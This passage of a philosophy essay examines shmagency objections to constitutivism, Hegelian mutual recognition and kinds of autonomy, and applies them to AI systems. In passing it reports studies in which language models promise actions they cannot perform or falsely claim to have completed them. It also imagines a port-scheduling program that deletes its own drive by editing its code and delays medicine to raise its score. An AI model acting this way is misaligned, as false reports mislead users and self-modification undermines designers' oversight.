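Ferrero rejects the first premise, which he thinks is true of games but not of agency. He argues that agency includes every other activity, so someone who gives up chess for the piano exercises her agency throughout. She can also put chess aside while she considers whether it is worth playing, but she can't put her agency aside while she considers whether to be an agent, because considering what there is reason to do is part of what agents do. So a shmagent that really asks for a reason is already an agent. A being with no interest in reasons might make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks this would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot reciting a "shmagency mantra" would.

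Enoch also suggested that someone might be an agent only half-heartedly, under protest. People can play games this way, as when a prisoner forced to play chess at gunpoint just goes through the motions. But the prisoner does so to stay alive, so he is still acting in the full sense. Ferrero concludes that nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

Silverstein agrees that agency differs from chess but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for it, since people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. They can't escape it deliberately without performing one last action, but he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, and that doesn't make his office inescapable.

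In his view, Enoch's question is ambiguous. It makes sense, and can be urgent, when asked by someone who is already an agent. A soldier may wonder whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Whatever norm governs action determines what he should do, and it may require him to give up his agency. This wouldn't undermine the norm. If pleasure were the aim of all action, for example, the norm might require people to deliberate less, because those who chase pleasure too eagerly often miss it. They would still be following the norm when they deliberated less.

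Silverstein argues that the question has no force when it is asked from outside, on behalf of something that isn't an agent, because only a being that can act on reasoning has reasons to act. A sleeper has no reason to wake up, because waking isn't something he does for a reason. Enoch could reply that shmagents have reasons for "shmactions". Silverstein answers that one could equally say that rocks perform "ractions", and the new word wouldn't give rocks any reasons.

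Neither reply guarantees that an agent who asks whether to be an agent will find that she should. Ferrero admits that such an agent might find no reason to be one. The agent would then be in a strange position, because anything she did in response would still be an exercise of the agency she had no reason for.

### Inescapability and authority

Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, replied that even if people can't escape from agency, this doesn't show that its standards have any authority over them. He describes a man who thinks patriotism is unjustified but is stirred by the flag and the national anthem, and has tried and failed to stop caring. The man can still ask whether he ought to care, and he is fairly confident that he ought not to. In the same way, a person might be unable to stop aiming at self-understanding and still wonder whether it deserves her attention.

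Enoch also denies that it matters whether anyone can consistently be a shmagent. A philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind may be a hypocrite, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem. Similarly, Enoch thinks that showing that the shmagent contradicts himself does not vindicate agency.

The example of the patriot shows that inescapability alone can't make a standard binding. This is a bigger problem for Katsafanas than for Ferrero, because Katsafanas relies on inescapability to give norms their authority. According to Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Ferrero answers that he never meant inescapability to explain why any norm binds us. He uses it only to show that nobody can challenge the norms of agency from outside.

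Constitutivists therefore still have to explain where the authority of these aims comes from. Silverstein suggests that being a reason for action may consist in bearing on the aim of action, much as being water consists in being H₂O. If so, it would make no sense to ask for a further reason to care about the aim. This would answer Enoch, but it doesn't follow from the claim that everyone has the aim, so it needs its own argument.

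### Reasons on Mars

Leffler thinks the replies to Enoch's original question succeed. He defends them, for example, against the philosopher Evan Tiffany, who argues that the agency nobody can escape is very thin. On Tiffany's view, a person must be able to act for reasons to ask whether to be an agent, but she may not need anything as demanding as a commitment to the categorical imperative. Leffler answers that this begs the question, because constitutivists hold that acting for reasons already includes the demanding part.

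But he thinks the objection returns if one imagines more sophisticated shmagents. His Martians are intelligent and well informed, and ordinary beliefs and desires explain everything they do. They have no maxims and no concern with universal laws, so on Korsgaard's theory they don't act. Yet a Martian can notice that a fact counts in favour of a plan, weigh it against other facts and come to a conclusion. Leffler argues from this case roughly as follows:

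1. Constitutivists explain reasons by features that all agents have.
2. The Martians lack those features, but they have reasons, or something that plays exactly the same role.
3. So something else must explain the Martians' reasons.
4. A good theory would explain the same thing in the same way wherever it occurs.
5. So constitutivism is probably false, even about human reasons.

The fourth step is open to question because similar things can have different explanations. Birds and bats both fly, for example, but they evolved wings separately. Leffler replies that he can always add to the description of the Martians until they seem to have reasons in the ordinary sense.

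Silverstein's paper suggests a different response. Enoch promised to accept the constitutivist's theory of action and object only to deriving norms from it, but someone who says that the Martians have reasons is disputing the theory itself. This seems right, but it doesn't help Korsgaard much, because if the Martians are possible and do act for reasons, her account of action is wrong even if constitutivism as a general strategy survives. Leffler doesn't reject the strategy and allows that some version of it may avoid the problem.

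### A shmagent that engineers could build

The Martian is hypothetical, and a human being can't remove her own aim of self-understanding to see what life is like without it. Engineers may be able to choose whether a machine has such an aim. The learner in ULEE already lacks Katsafanas's aim once training ends, and MAGELLAN has no drive to understand itself, but these programs are too simple to be convincing shmagents. Eko is far more capable, though nobody knows whether its training gave it one of these aims.

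A better example would be a program that runs a container port. It forecasts tides and arrivals, divides the day's work into smaller goals and compares plans for reaching them. When a crane breaks down, it makes a new plan, and if the harbour master asks why, it correctly lists the facts that led to the new plan. But it always takes the easiest route to its goals, so it doesn't seek resistance. It reports on its conduct but has no tendency to make that conduct fit its reports. It applies a scoring rule that its designers chose, and never considers whether it can endorse that rule as its own.

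Ferrero doubts that a shmagent could exist. He sees no reason to expect a being that is indifferent to the standards of agency to behave like an agent, except by coincidence. He compares Enoch's description of the shmagent to an old joke in which the telegraph works like a very long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, and radio works the same way but without the dog.

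Engineers could test Ferrero's doubt by building some versions of the port planner with a drive to keep their behaviour in line with their self-descriptions, and some without. If the versions without it kept abandoning their plans halfway, then planning of this kind would seem to depend on something like Velleman's aim. If they ran the port as well as the others, Velleman could no longer claim that capable planning requires that aim, though he could still deny that such planning is action.

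Leaving agency also means something different for the planner than for people. People leave it by falling asleep, losing consciousness or dying, and they usually do little afterwards. Suppose the planner had the drive towards self-understanding and could edit its own code. It might conclude that the drive was slowing it down and delete the drive. Ferrero could rightly say that the planner made this decision as an agent. But it would still be bringing ships in afterwards, and it might never have a reason to restore the drive.

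The planner's designers would also face a practical version of Enoch's question when deciding whether to build an agent or a shmagent. They could ask it without confusion or self-defeat, because they are agents asking about a system other than themselves. Their answer would depend on their own reasons, such as cost or safety, and wouldn't by itself give the planner any reason to care about the aim.

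### Is the port planner an agent?

A constitutivist can say that the planner is not an agent and that its goals give it no reasons. Suppose it delays a ship carrying medicine because unloading a larger ship first gives a higher score. On this view, the planner has done nothing wrong because it is not capable of action, though the people who built and run it may have acted wrongly. This reply protects the theory, and most people would probably accept it for a simple scheduling program.

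This view becomes less attractive as the system becomes more capable. Silverstein says that squirrels do many things but never act for reasons, and that a shmagent would be at best a creature driven by its desires. The constitutivist would have to put the planner in the same class, even if it could discuss the delayed medicine with the harbour master and change its plan in response to a good argument. He would also have to say that the planner couldn't be irrational, since it would have no reason even to take the means to its own goals. Leffler suggests that someone who insists on this use of "reason" could call what such beings have "shmeasons", but shmeasons would guide the planner just as reasons guide people.

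The alternative is to accept that the planner is an agent and that the constitutivist has described only a human kind of agency. This would supply the argument that Leffler thinks Tiffany lacks, by showing that there is a thinner form of agency without the demanding aim. Katsafanas could accept this fairly easily, since he already allows that beings without drives would be subject to different norms. Korsgaard would find it much harder to accept, because she wants to show that the categorical imperative binds every being that acts on reasons.

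Her principles might still bind human beings, who can't exchange their constitution for the planner's. But the planner's reasons would then need a different explanation. If that explanation mentioned only the planner's ability to recognise and weigh considerations, it would seem to apply to people too, and the special aim would not be needed to explain their reasons.

Leffler finds a possible way around this in the work of the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were perfectly coherent. The planner might then have reasons without having any special aim now. Leffler objects that Smith hasn't shown why the wishes of a perfectly coherent counterpart should matter more than those of one that is coherent enough. A knife doesn't need to be perfectly sharp to cut bread. A further difficulty is that a perfectly coherent version of the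 planner might still care only about moving ships, unless coherence somehow requires concern for other people.

A system's skill at planning and pursuing goals is therefore not enough reason to expect moral norms to apply to it. Norms that come from agency don't apply to the planner if it isn't an agent, and even if it is one, norms that come from the proposed aim don't apply unless it has that aim. Its designers could install the aim, but they would still need an argument from the aim to morality, which is the weakest step in the arguments that Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas offer. Even a successful argument would show only that the planner ought to let the medicine through, and the planner might still not do so.

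A realist like W. D. Ross could say that delaying the medicine is wrong whatever the planner aims at, if the planner can understand why the patients need it. On his view, the planner would have a duty not to delay the medicine because it could recognise that duty, and a planner that moved ships just as well but lacked this understanding would not have the duty.

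## Autonomy as a standing among others

Suppose the program that runs the container port had told the hospital that it would unload the medicine by noon. If the program can make promises, the hospital has a legitimate complaint about the delay, whatever the program's goals are. Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas look for the source of an agent's obligations within the agent. Kant's successors Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel looked for it in the relations between agents, and the American philosophers Robert Pippin, Terry Pinkard and Robert Brandom have developed their approach. They keep Kant's idea that an autonomous person can be bound only by what she acknowledges as binding, but they think that she alone does not decide what that acknowledgment commits her to.

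### From obedience to recognition

In *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, Brandom (2015) presents the history of this idea as a series of answers to where obligations come from. The oldest answer is that they come from the commands of a superior. Thomas Hobbes thought God may command us because he has irresistible power to punish us, and John Locke added that God created us. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf objected that strength alone obliges nobody, and that a superior must also have done his subordinates some great service or have their consent. Leibniz then pointed out that if a superior must be entitled to command, it would be circular to derive that entitlement from another superior's command. So there must be a different source for at least one normative status, meaning a standing, such as being committed, entitled or responsible, that others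 can recognise and hold one to.

Kant thought that people bind themselves. On Brandom's reading, a self is whatever can take on commitments, and it takes one on whenever it judges something. Someone who judges that a bridge is unsafe becomes responsible for accepting what follows, for having reasons, and for giving up any belief that conflicts with it. Kant thought each person could do this alone, but Hegel thought it took several people. I undertake a commitment, others attribute it to me and hold me to it, and I accept their authority to do so while claiming the same authority over them. Brandom calls this mutual recognition, and he thinks it creates both the commitments and the selves who have them. Pippin likewise calls being an agent an "achieved social status", like being a citizen or a professor, in a passage quoted in a review of *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*.

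### A promise about a garden

Priya promises her neighbour Daniel to look after his garden in August. The month is very hot, she waters once, and the beans die. When Daniel complains, she says that by "look after" she only meant keeping an eye on it. She may be sincere, but she made the promise in words that she and Daniel share, and looking after a garden in a heatwave includes watering it regularly.

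Priya could decide whether to make the promise, but now that she has made it, only Daniel, or someone he names, can release her from it. Neither of them can decide alone what it requires, so Daniel can't later claim that it included building him a greenhouse. The promise also carries the same responsibilities as a judgment. Priya should have had some reason to think she could do the job, she has to accept that it means getting up early to water, and she has to cancel the fortnight in Spain that conflicts with it.

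This suggests an answer to the paradox of self-legislation, the worry that I can repeal any law I make for myself. The paradox assumes that one person has authority over both whether a law binds her and its content. Priya has only the first kind of authority. The promise is her own because she made it, but she can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, so it binds her.

Pinkard's regress remains, since Priya seems to need a norm that makes promises binding before she can bind herself by making one. Khurana (2013), in *Paradoxes of Autonomy*, argues that this problem comes from picturing autonomy as passing a law, and proposes picturing it as taking part in a practice instead. Children, for example, learn to promise from people who already do it, and gradually make the norms of promising their own, so nobody has to start from a position outside all norms. Khurana still thinks that some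 tension between freedom and law will always remain.

Kant would not be satisfied, because Priya could have declined to make the promise, but she can't decline the duty not to deceive Daniel. If norms bind only those who acknowledge them, a scoundrel who acknowledges none seems to escape them. Brandom could reply that everyone acknowledges some norms, because even a scoundrel makes judgments and so gives other people the authority to point out what follows from them. That commits the scoundrel to some norms of reasoning, but not obviously to honesty. The Hegelian answer therefore works better for commitments people undertake than for Kant's moral law.

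### Could anyone be an agent alone?

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, calls Korsgaard's picture of agency "inside-out", because her agent first reflects on herself and can then extend this relation to anyone else she meets. Fichte's picture is "outside-in", because he thought that another person's summons first makes someone an agent.

Samuel suspects that Korsgaard can't explain what people owe to one another. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then walk past one with a scowl, I have let myself down but not wronged the stranger. Samuel worries that on Korsgaard's view all my duties to others are like this one, concerning other people but owed to myself. Priya, by contrast, owes it to Daniel to water the garden.

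Samuel's alternative is that agency itself is social. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can step back from her inclinations and ask whether they give her good reasons.
2. To do this, she has to see her own immediate verdict as something open to challenge.
3. Disagreement from something she regards as a mere instrument won't make her see this, because she can dismiss it as a faulty reading.
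4. The challenge has to come from someone she recognises as a judge, and who she sees is recognising her as a judge too.
5. So she can step back only if she stands in relations of mutual recognition.
6. So nobody can be an agent alone.

This seems circular, since people would have to recognise one another as agents before any of them was one. Samuel thinks the circle is harmless because people find, once they can reflect, that they already stand in these relations, rather than building them piece by piece.

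The fourth step is the most doubtful. A hiker who is sure the path goes left, and ends up in a bog, can learn to distrust her sense of direction without anyone disagreeing with her. Samuel could reply that ending up in the bog corrects her belief without calling her standing as a judge into question. Even if that reply works, the argument may show only how people become agents. Someone shipwrecked alone for years would still weigh reasons, though by standards she had learned from others.

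### Goals that bind nobody

When agent 10 on the island settled for juggling ten cycles instead of fifty, it broke no promise to another agent, because it had made none. If it had promised another agent fifty cycles, it would have needed that agent's permission to stop at ten.

MAGELLAN is in the same position when it stops practising with plants. A system could generate thousands of goals in this way without acquiring the standing that Brandom describes, because it alone would have the authority to drop them. People also make private resolutions and blame themselves for abandoning them. A Hegelian can say that they are applying to themselves a practice they learned with others, just as people write secret diaries in a public language.

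Language models make promises to people, or at least produce the words. People may treat those words as a commitment even if the system doesn't track it. A system may also track commitments, its own and other people's, without being answerable for any of them. The standing Hegelians have in mind also requires that the system can be answerable for what it undertakes and can hold others to account.

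### Promises that nothing will keep

A chatbot that runs only when its user writes to it may still say it will remind her of something tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, because it usually declined or asked a question. But even when tools were available, every model sometimes promised an action without using the tool needed to carry it out.

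Even if a system can't do what it promised, that doesn't prove it made no promise, since people also promise things they can't do. The difference is that Daniel can seek redress from Priya for the dead beans, but a user who misses her rent payment can get it only from the people behind the chatbot.

Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's theory in *Asymmetric Communication* to argue that all conversation between people and language models is one-sided in this way. People decide whether the output is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. The model produces sentences, but only people keep track of what each participant is committed and entitled to. Fenoglio says making models more capable won't change this.

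### Keeping track of who owes what

Some models can nevertheless keep track of commitments, at least with help. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated team chat in which an assistant promises a colleague, say Alice, that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Later, Alice, a person she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot tells the assistant not to bother. By default, only Alice or the person she put in charge can release the assistant from its promise.

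Without a written policy, the models made two kinds of mistake. The small Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged Alice's own cancellation but then lost track of it, and carried out the task in 69% of runs. Larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague directly told it to. A mere hint that the task was unnecessary led it to drop the promise in 86% of runs when the hint came from the manager and 22% when it came from a colleague. This is closer to the old model of obedience than to mutual recognition, because the assistant treats its promise as an order that someone else can cancel.

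A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a request almost eliminated this mistake in GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its promises. Without the policy, the models that kept a ledger still recorded releases from people who had no right to give them in 42% to 85% of runs.

A rule may be the model's own even if the operator supplied it, since Priya can bind herself by a promise without having invented promising. A more demanding test is whether a system can learn a community's norms from how its members respond. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent among agents that shared their reasoning about hard questions only with those who followed an arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Newcomers that didn't follow it received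 "No response." Those that had only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model.

Extra components for inferring norms helped, but the newcomers then also copied the other agents' quirks. In one case, the real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring the made-up word "velmish". The models that best followed the norm also copied the most quirks, and they kept copying them even when the researchers penalised it. These agents did not distinguish what others would hold them to from what others merely happened to do, and taking part in a practice requires that distinction.

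### Being answerable

Even perfect scores on such tests wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio, whose criterion is "not behavioral but positional". An agent can undertake a commitment only if it occupies a position where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. Similarly, someone who behaves exactly like a judge is not a judge unless she holds the office.

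Engineers and institutions could supply parts of this position. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists answerability, responsibility for a task and keeping proper logs among the norms that make up accountability. Alice's team could require the assistant to explain and repair its mistakes, and could reserve the power to take away its right to book rooms. The team could also let the assistant contest unfair accusations, and take it seriously when it complained that a colleague had failed to send it the agenda he had promised. In one of Wei and colleagues' runs, GPT-6.1 Sol came a little closer to this when it checked with Alice, told the colleague who had tried to cancel, and then booked the room, although the set-up gave it no way to hold that colleague to any obligation.

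It is unclear whether losing the right to book rooms would be a sanction for a system that has no use for it. Still, Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the required position. If they could, the asymmetry depends partly on current institutions and is less fixed than the claim about capability suggests.

### Does recognition create the standing?

Many people will think this approach is backwards, since we recognise people as agents because of what they already are. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, bases the agency of AI systems on capacities such as responding to reasons, and proposes that people and AI systems could bind each other by a social contract. On this view, recognition acknowledges a standing that already exists. An enslaved woman is still an agent even though her owner treats her as property.

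A Hegelian can reply that the enslaved woman and her fellow slaves make promises and hold one another to them, whatever the owner thinks. The Hegelian can also distinguish being fit for a status from having it. Priya's abilities make her fit to take on commitments, but she needs Daniel's recognition to be obliged to water the garden. This explains particular commitments well, but it is less convincing about the basic standing to make any commitments. Refusing to recognise a capable person is a mistake about her, which implies that there was already a fact about her to recognise. The most defensible version of the view is probably that certain capacities give someone a claim to recognition, and that recognition then makes particular commitments possible.

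A related objection is that whole communities can be wrong. *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems* argues that Pippin's account denies legitimacy to a person who acts on her own reasons against the prevailing order. Brandom can reply that the content of a norm is both "prospectively made and retrospectively found". A country that declares all its citizens equal and then denies women the vote has committed itself to more than it admits. It can't redefine its principle to suit itself, just as Priya can't redefine her promise, so a campaigner can appeal to that commitment. But a community with consistently cruel principles may have made no commitment she could appeal to. Russon, in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, accepts Brandom's analysis of recognition but thinks Brandom underrates the role of reason in agency, and a lone critic would need reason most in such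 a community.

### Is it our decision?

If autonomy depends on recognition, people could apparently make an AI system autonomous by voting to recognize it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that the law already gives companies standing to own property and sue, but he distinguishes this legal agency from moral agency. A legislature could already give the port program the same powers.

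But that would not be mutual recognition. Samuel gives the example of two friends who see each other across a park, one of them through a reflection in a window, when neither knows that the other has seen her. Each recognises the other, but they don't share the recognition. For the recognition to be mutual, the port program would have to treat the harbour master as someone who can hold it to account and know that he regards it in the same way, and no statute can bring that about.

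So our decision would not be enough to make a system autonomous, but it might still be necessary. If it is, a system could meet every requirement on its side and lack autonomy only because people refused to recognise it. If capacities give someone a claim to recognition, this refusal would at least be a mistake. Recognition might not have to come from people, though. Fenoglio holds that conventions among AI systems count as norms only if humans take them up at some stage, but Brandom's account of mutual recognition doesn't seem to require the participants to be human. If two port programs could make promises to each other, object when a promise was broken and accept the objection as fair, they might have this standing with each other whatever we decided.

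## Principled autonomy and personal autonomy

Two port programs that held each other to their promises would have a kind of autonomy, but not the everyday kind, which means running one's own life. Writers on AI often use the word in this everyday sense while crediting the idea to Kant. Totschnig, for example, treats giving oneself the law as choosing one's goal. Onora O'Neill thinks Kant's idea and the modern one are different. She calls Kant's "principled autonomy" and the modern one "individual autonomy", which many philosophers call personal autonomy.

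### What each kind belongs to

Personal autonomy is a feature of people. O'Neill (2002), in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, says that writers on medical ethics usually understand it as independence, which people can have in some matters and not others, and to different degrees. She recalls a student who joined some male students in running naked across Broadway and felt that she had finally proved she was autonomous. The student had perhaps shown independence from her parents or from convention, though O'Neill wonders whether she was deferring to the men. O'Neill argues that independence has no fixed moral value, because it can be heroic, trivial or brutal.

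Principled autonomy is a feature of principles. According to O'Neill's *Autonomy* (2003), Kant applied the word "autonomy" to principles of action, not to selves or ways of choosing. A principle is autonomous only if it has the form of a law and everyone could adopt it. "Keep your promises" passes this test, while the maxim of borrowing on a false promise fails it.

### Endorsing one's desires

The best-known account of personal autonomy comes from a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt. People have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to be moved by that craving. If he gives in, he acts against the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A wanton can be very clever at getting what he wants, but he has no view about what should move him.

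Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account but put more emphasis on the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and change them. He also required that nobody manipulate this reflection. *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* gives the example of a woman who agrees to cosmetic surgery because she has been brainwashed. She may want the operation and approve of wanting it, but her approval came from the brainwashing.

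The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a regress that threatens such accounts. If a desire needs a second-order desire to make it one's own, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order desire, and so on. Philosophers usually respond by adding conditions on how the person reflects or on how she came to have her desires. These conditions may stop the regress, but then endorsement alone no longer makes a desire one's own.

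Joseph Raz looked at whole lives instead of single desires. He thought an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which requires certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of worthwhile options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit who can decide only things like whether to drink now or later. The man might endorse every choice he makes, but his options are too trivial for him to shape his life through them.

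### The swindler and the postmistress

Suppose Victor grew up on a farm that his parents expected him to take over. He left, tried acting and selling cars, and after thinking hard about what he enjoyed, concluded that it was winning people's trust and then cheating them. He approves of this desire and has never regretted following it. Victor has personal autonomy by the standards of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Raz, although Raz could add that autonomy is valuable only when people use it for something worthwhile. But not everyone could adopt Victor's principle, because there would soon be no trust left to exploit. O'Neill's own example is the Athenian general Alcibiades, whom she calls "splendidly autonomous" and who betrayed everyone who trusted him.

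A person can act on autonomous principles without being the author of her life in Raz's sense. Agnes, for example, took over the village post office at eighteen, when her mother fell ill, and has run it for forty years. She never asked whether she wanted this life, and nobody offered her another. Yet she won't open other people's letters or overcharge a customer who can't count, because she thinks people may act only on rules that everyone could adopt.

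Her case is less clear on Frankfurt's account. When she feels curious about a letter and refuses to let it move her, she takes a view about her own desires, which a wanton never does. Acting on principle may therefore give her some personal autonomy, at least in the matters the principle covers, but she can act on principle without having chosen how to spend forty years.

*Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* argues that O'Neill and Raz separate principled autonomy from personal autonomy too sharply. It holds that people can will their personal ends autonomously if they pursue them only on the condition that this respects everyone's dignity. Someone who wants to paint a landscape this weekend, but stops when his child needs a doctor, shows that his wish to paint is conditional. If the paper is right, Kant has room for personal projects. But by this standard Victor isn't personally autonomous,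 so the paper unites the two ideas only by building Kant's moral condition into the modern idea of personal autonomy.

The paper also distinguishes having an autonomous will from willing autonomously. Kant attributes an autonomous will to every rational being, but people achieve autonomous willing only when they govern themselves by the moral law. By this distinction, Victor has an autonomous will but doesn't will autonomously.

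### Objectives set in advance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, mean personal autonomy when they deny that current AI systems are autonomous. They say that an autonomous agent must generate, modify and prioritise its own goals, choose from a range of meaningful options, and be able to examine and revise its values. They argue that current systems fail the first requirement because designers specify in advance what the systems optimise, the second because the systems weigh options by criteria that others supplied, and the third because the systems can't revise the values they acquired in training.

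Goal generation contributes most to the first requirement. MAGELLAN meets it only in part, because it sets priorities among its goals but can't modify its overall aim. Eko has a stronger claim to meeting it, because nobody gave it an objective or a score. The island agents also learned new ways of throwing blocks and used them later, which counts against Formosa and colleagues' claim that language models can't adapt to new contexts.

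They could answer that Eko's objectives ultimately come from the training that shaped what it tends to do. They compare AI systems with people who have grown up under severe oppression and may sincerely endorse the values that others imposed on them. The comparison is imperfect because an oppressed woman has interests that her upbringing taught her to neglect, such as education, whereas it is unclear what prior interests training could have suppressed in a model. Since people also get their first values from others, the argument depends mainly on whether a system can revise its values, and generating goals doesn't show that it can.

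### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's view of who counts as a full and equal member of society. For Rawls, this depends on two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth having and doing in life. From the second power they argue as follows:

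1. Rawls gives weight to people's claims because they are the authors and revisers of their own ends, not because of how strongly they feel about those ends.
2. A system could write an account of what it would be for its existence to go well, amend that account, and reliably act on it.
3. None of this obviously requires the system to feel anything.
4. So an AI system without feelings could in principle have the second power, and anyone who thinks it would count for less in such a system has to explain why.

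The second power is close to personal autonomy, and Victor clearly has it. The sense of justice is closer to principled autonomy, because it involves acting on terms that others could reasonably accept. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that current AI systems lack both powers and won't gain them unless designers deliberately build them in. They also consider the objection that a machine's ends would really come from its training. They reply that education also limits people's ideas of a good life, but people can still revise those ideas, sometimes with great effort.

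Goal generation would give such a system new candidates for its ends, but replacing an end is different from revising it. When MAGELLAN moves from plants to animals, it hasn't concluded that growing plants was a mistake or mattered less than it first seemed. A language model can easily write a defence of whatever it is doing, so the defence proves little unless a good objection would change what the model does next.

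Their account of the sense of justice is open to a different criticism. They understand acting from principle as a disposition to comply with rules even when breaking them would be advantageous, and suggest that a machine might get this disposition from a component that intercepts forbidden actions. That would make the machine reliable, but a thief doesn't become honest because a guard stops him from stealing. Kant would ask whether the machine itself treats the rule as a reason.

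### Who retains authority

An agent can also count as autonomous because of its relation to other parties. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) calls an agent delegated if someone holds a "mandate" over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on that party's behalf. If nobody holds one, the agent is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. A coding agent that works for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

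Dias Ferreira separates this relation from ownership. An autonomous agent still has an owner who keeps it running and can shut it down. The distinction helps settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. The party that gave a mandate is responsible while it is in force, and the owner is responsible otherwise.

On this definition, generating goals contributes nothing to autonomy. A personal assistant that thought of many useful projects for its user would still be delegated. If someone gave a program one fixed goal and then gave up all authority over it, the program would be autonomous, provided it met Dias Ferreira's minimum conditions for being an agent. Eko might also qualify, even though researchers reset its world every hour, because it wasn't acting on anybody's behalf.

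The definition is useful for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't capture either of O'Neill's ideas of autonomy. A lawyer whose client can revoke her mandate can still have chosen her career and can still refuse to lie in court. Ending the mandate would remove her authority to act for the client, but it wouldn't make her more self-governing.

### Selecting a goal and endorsing it

Even if goal generation isn't enough for personal autonomy, it might be a step towards it. One could argue for this as follows:

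1. Personally autonomous agents pursue ends that are their own.
2. An end that somebody else assigned is not one's own.
3. Most AI systems pursue only assigned ends.
4. So a system that generates its own goals has overcome one obstacle to personal autonomy.

The second premise is false as it stands, because an end imposed from outside can become a person's own. A conscript whom the army sends to work in a hospital may come to love nursing and stay for life. An end that arises inside a person is also not necessarily their own, as with an unwilling addict's craving. Frankfurt would say that ownership depends on whether the person endorses the end, and selecting a goal is not the same as endorsing it.

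MAGELLAN resembles a wanton in that it ranks its goals and moves between them efficiently but has no attitude towards the rule it uses to choose them. An engineer could add a second program that adjusted the rule whenever practice went badly. This would repeat the regress problem in Frankfurt's account, because the second program would also select by a rule that it didn't assess.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. People often find out what they value by trying things that nobody told them to do, as Victor did with acting. A system that only carried out instructions would have little chance to do this. Goal generation could therefore help a system that can already assess its goals, by giving it more goals to assess, but without that ability, better goal generation produces only more skill or variety.

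The range of options also matters, and Raz thought an adequate range includes choices with lasting consequences. Because of the hourly resets, Eko couldn't take on a project that changed the island for longer than an hour, however inventive it was.

Researchers could look for endorsement by giving an agent some control over its own habits. Suppose one new command let an island agent stop itself from idling for the next hour, and another let it block an activity it had praised in its notes. An agent that used only the first command, and used it after criticising its own idleness, would behave like an addict who throws away his supply, which a wanton would have no reason to do. The agent might still be copying stories about willpower, but it would have done more than select a goal.

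### Working without supervision

In discussions of AI governance, autonomy often means only that a system works without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade systems by their degree of autonomy so that regulators can match oversight to the system. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, fully autonomous AI both develops its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. A system could meet either condition without the other. MAGELLAN would choose its goals in the same way if an engineer watched every choice and could shut it down, and a bread machine carries out a fixed task without supervision.

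Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe robotic laboratories that form hypotheses, test them and use the results to form new ones without human feedback. They call these laboratories "self-driven" and distinguish this from Kant's self-governance, because people still prescribe what the laboratories do and how.

Independence from oversight is different from both personal and principled autonomy. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. He kept his personal autonomy because he gave up control temporarily to do what he had decided was best. An AI system with principled autonomy might also accept inspection, because everyone could adopt the rule of letting people check work that might seriously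 harm them.

Respect for autonomy gives us a reason not to interfere with someone who can judge how to live or recognise what she owes to others. A system that merely runs without supervision has no such claim to be left alone. This distinction matters when people argue that humans should not interfere with autonomous machines.
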